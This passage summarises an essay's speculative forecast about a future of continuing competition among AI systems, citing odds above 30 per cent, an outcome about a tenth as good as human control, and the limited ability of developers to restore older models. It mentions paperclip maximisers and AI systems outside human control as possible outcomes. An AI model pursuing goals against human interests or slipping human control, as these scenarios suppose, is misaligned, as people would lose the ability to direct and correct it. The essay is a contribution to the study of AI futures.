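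The essay's author puts the chance of continuing competition above 30 per cent. Such competition would favour neither paperclip maximisers nor systems that tried to serve human values forever, since both would have to spend effort keeping their successors faithful. The author guesses that the result would be about a tenth as good as a future under human control. Early choices could still matter, because competition doesn't erase everything. Animals today, for example, carry traits from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago. But a developer could restore an old model only while it could withstand falling behind its rivals.
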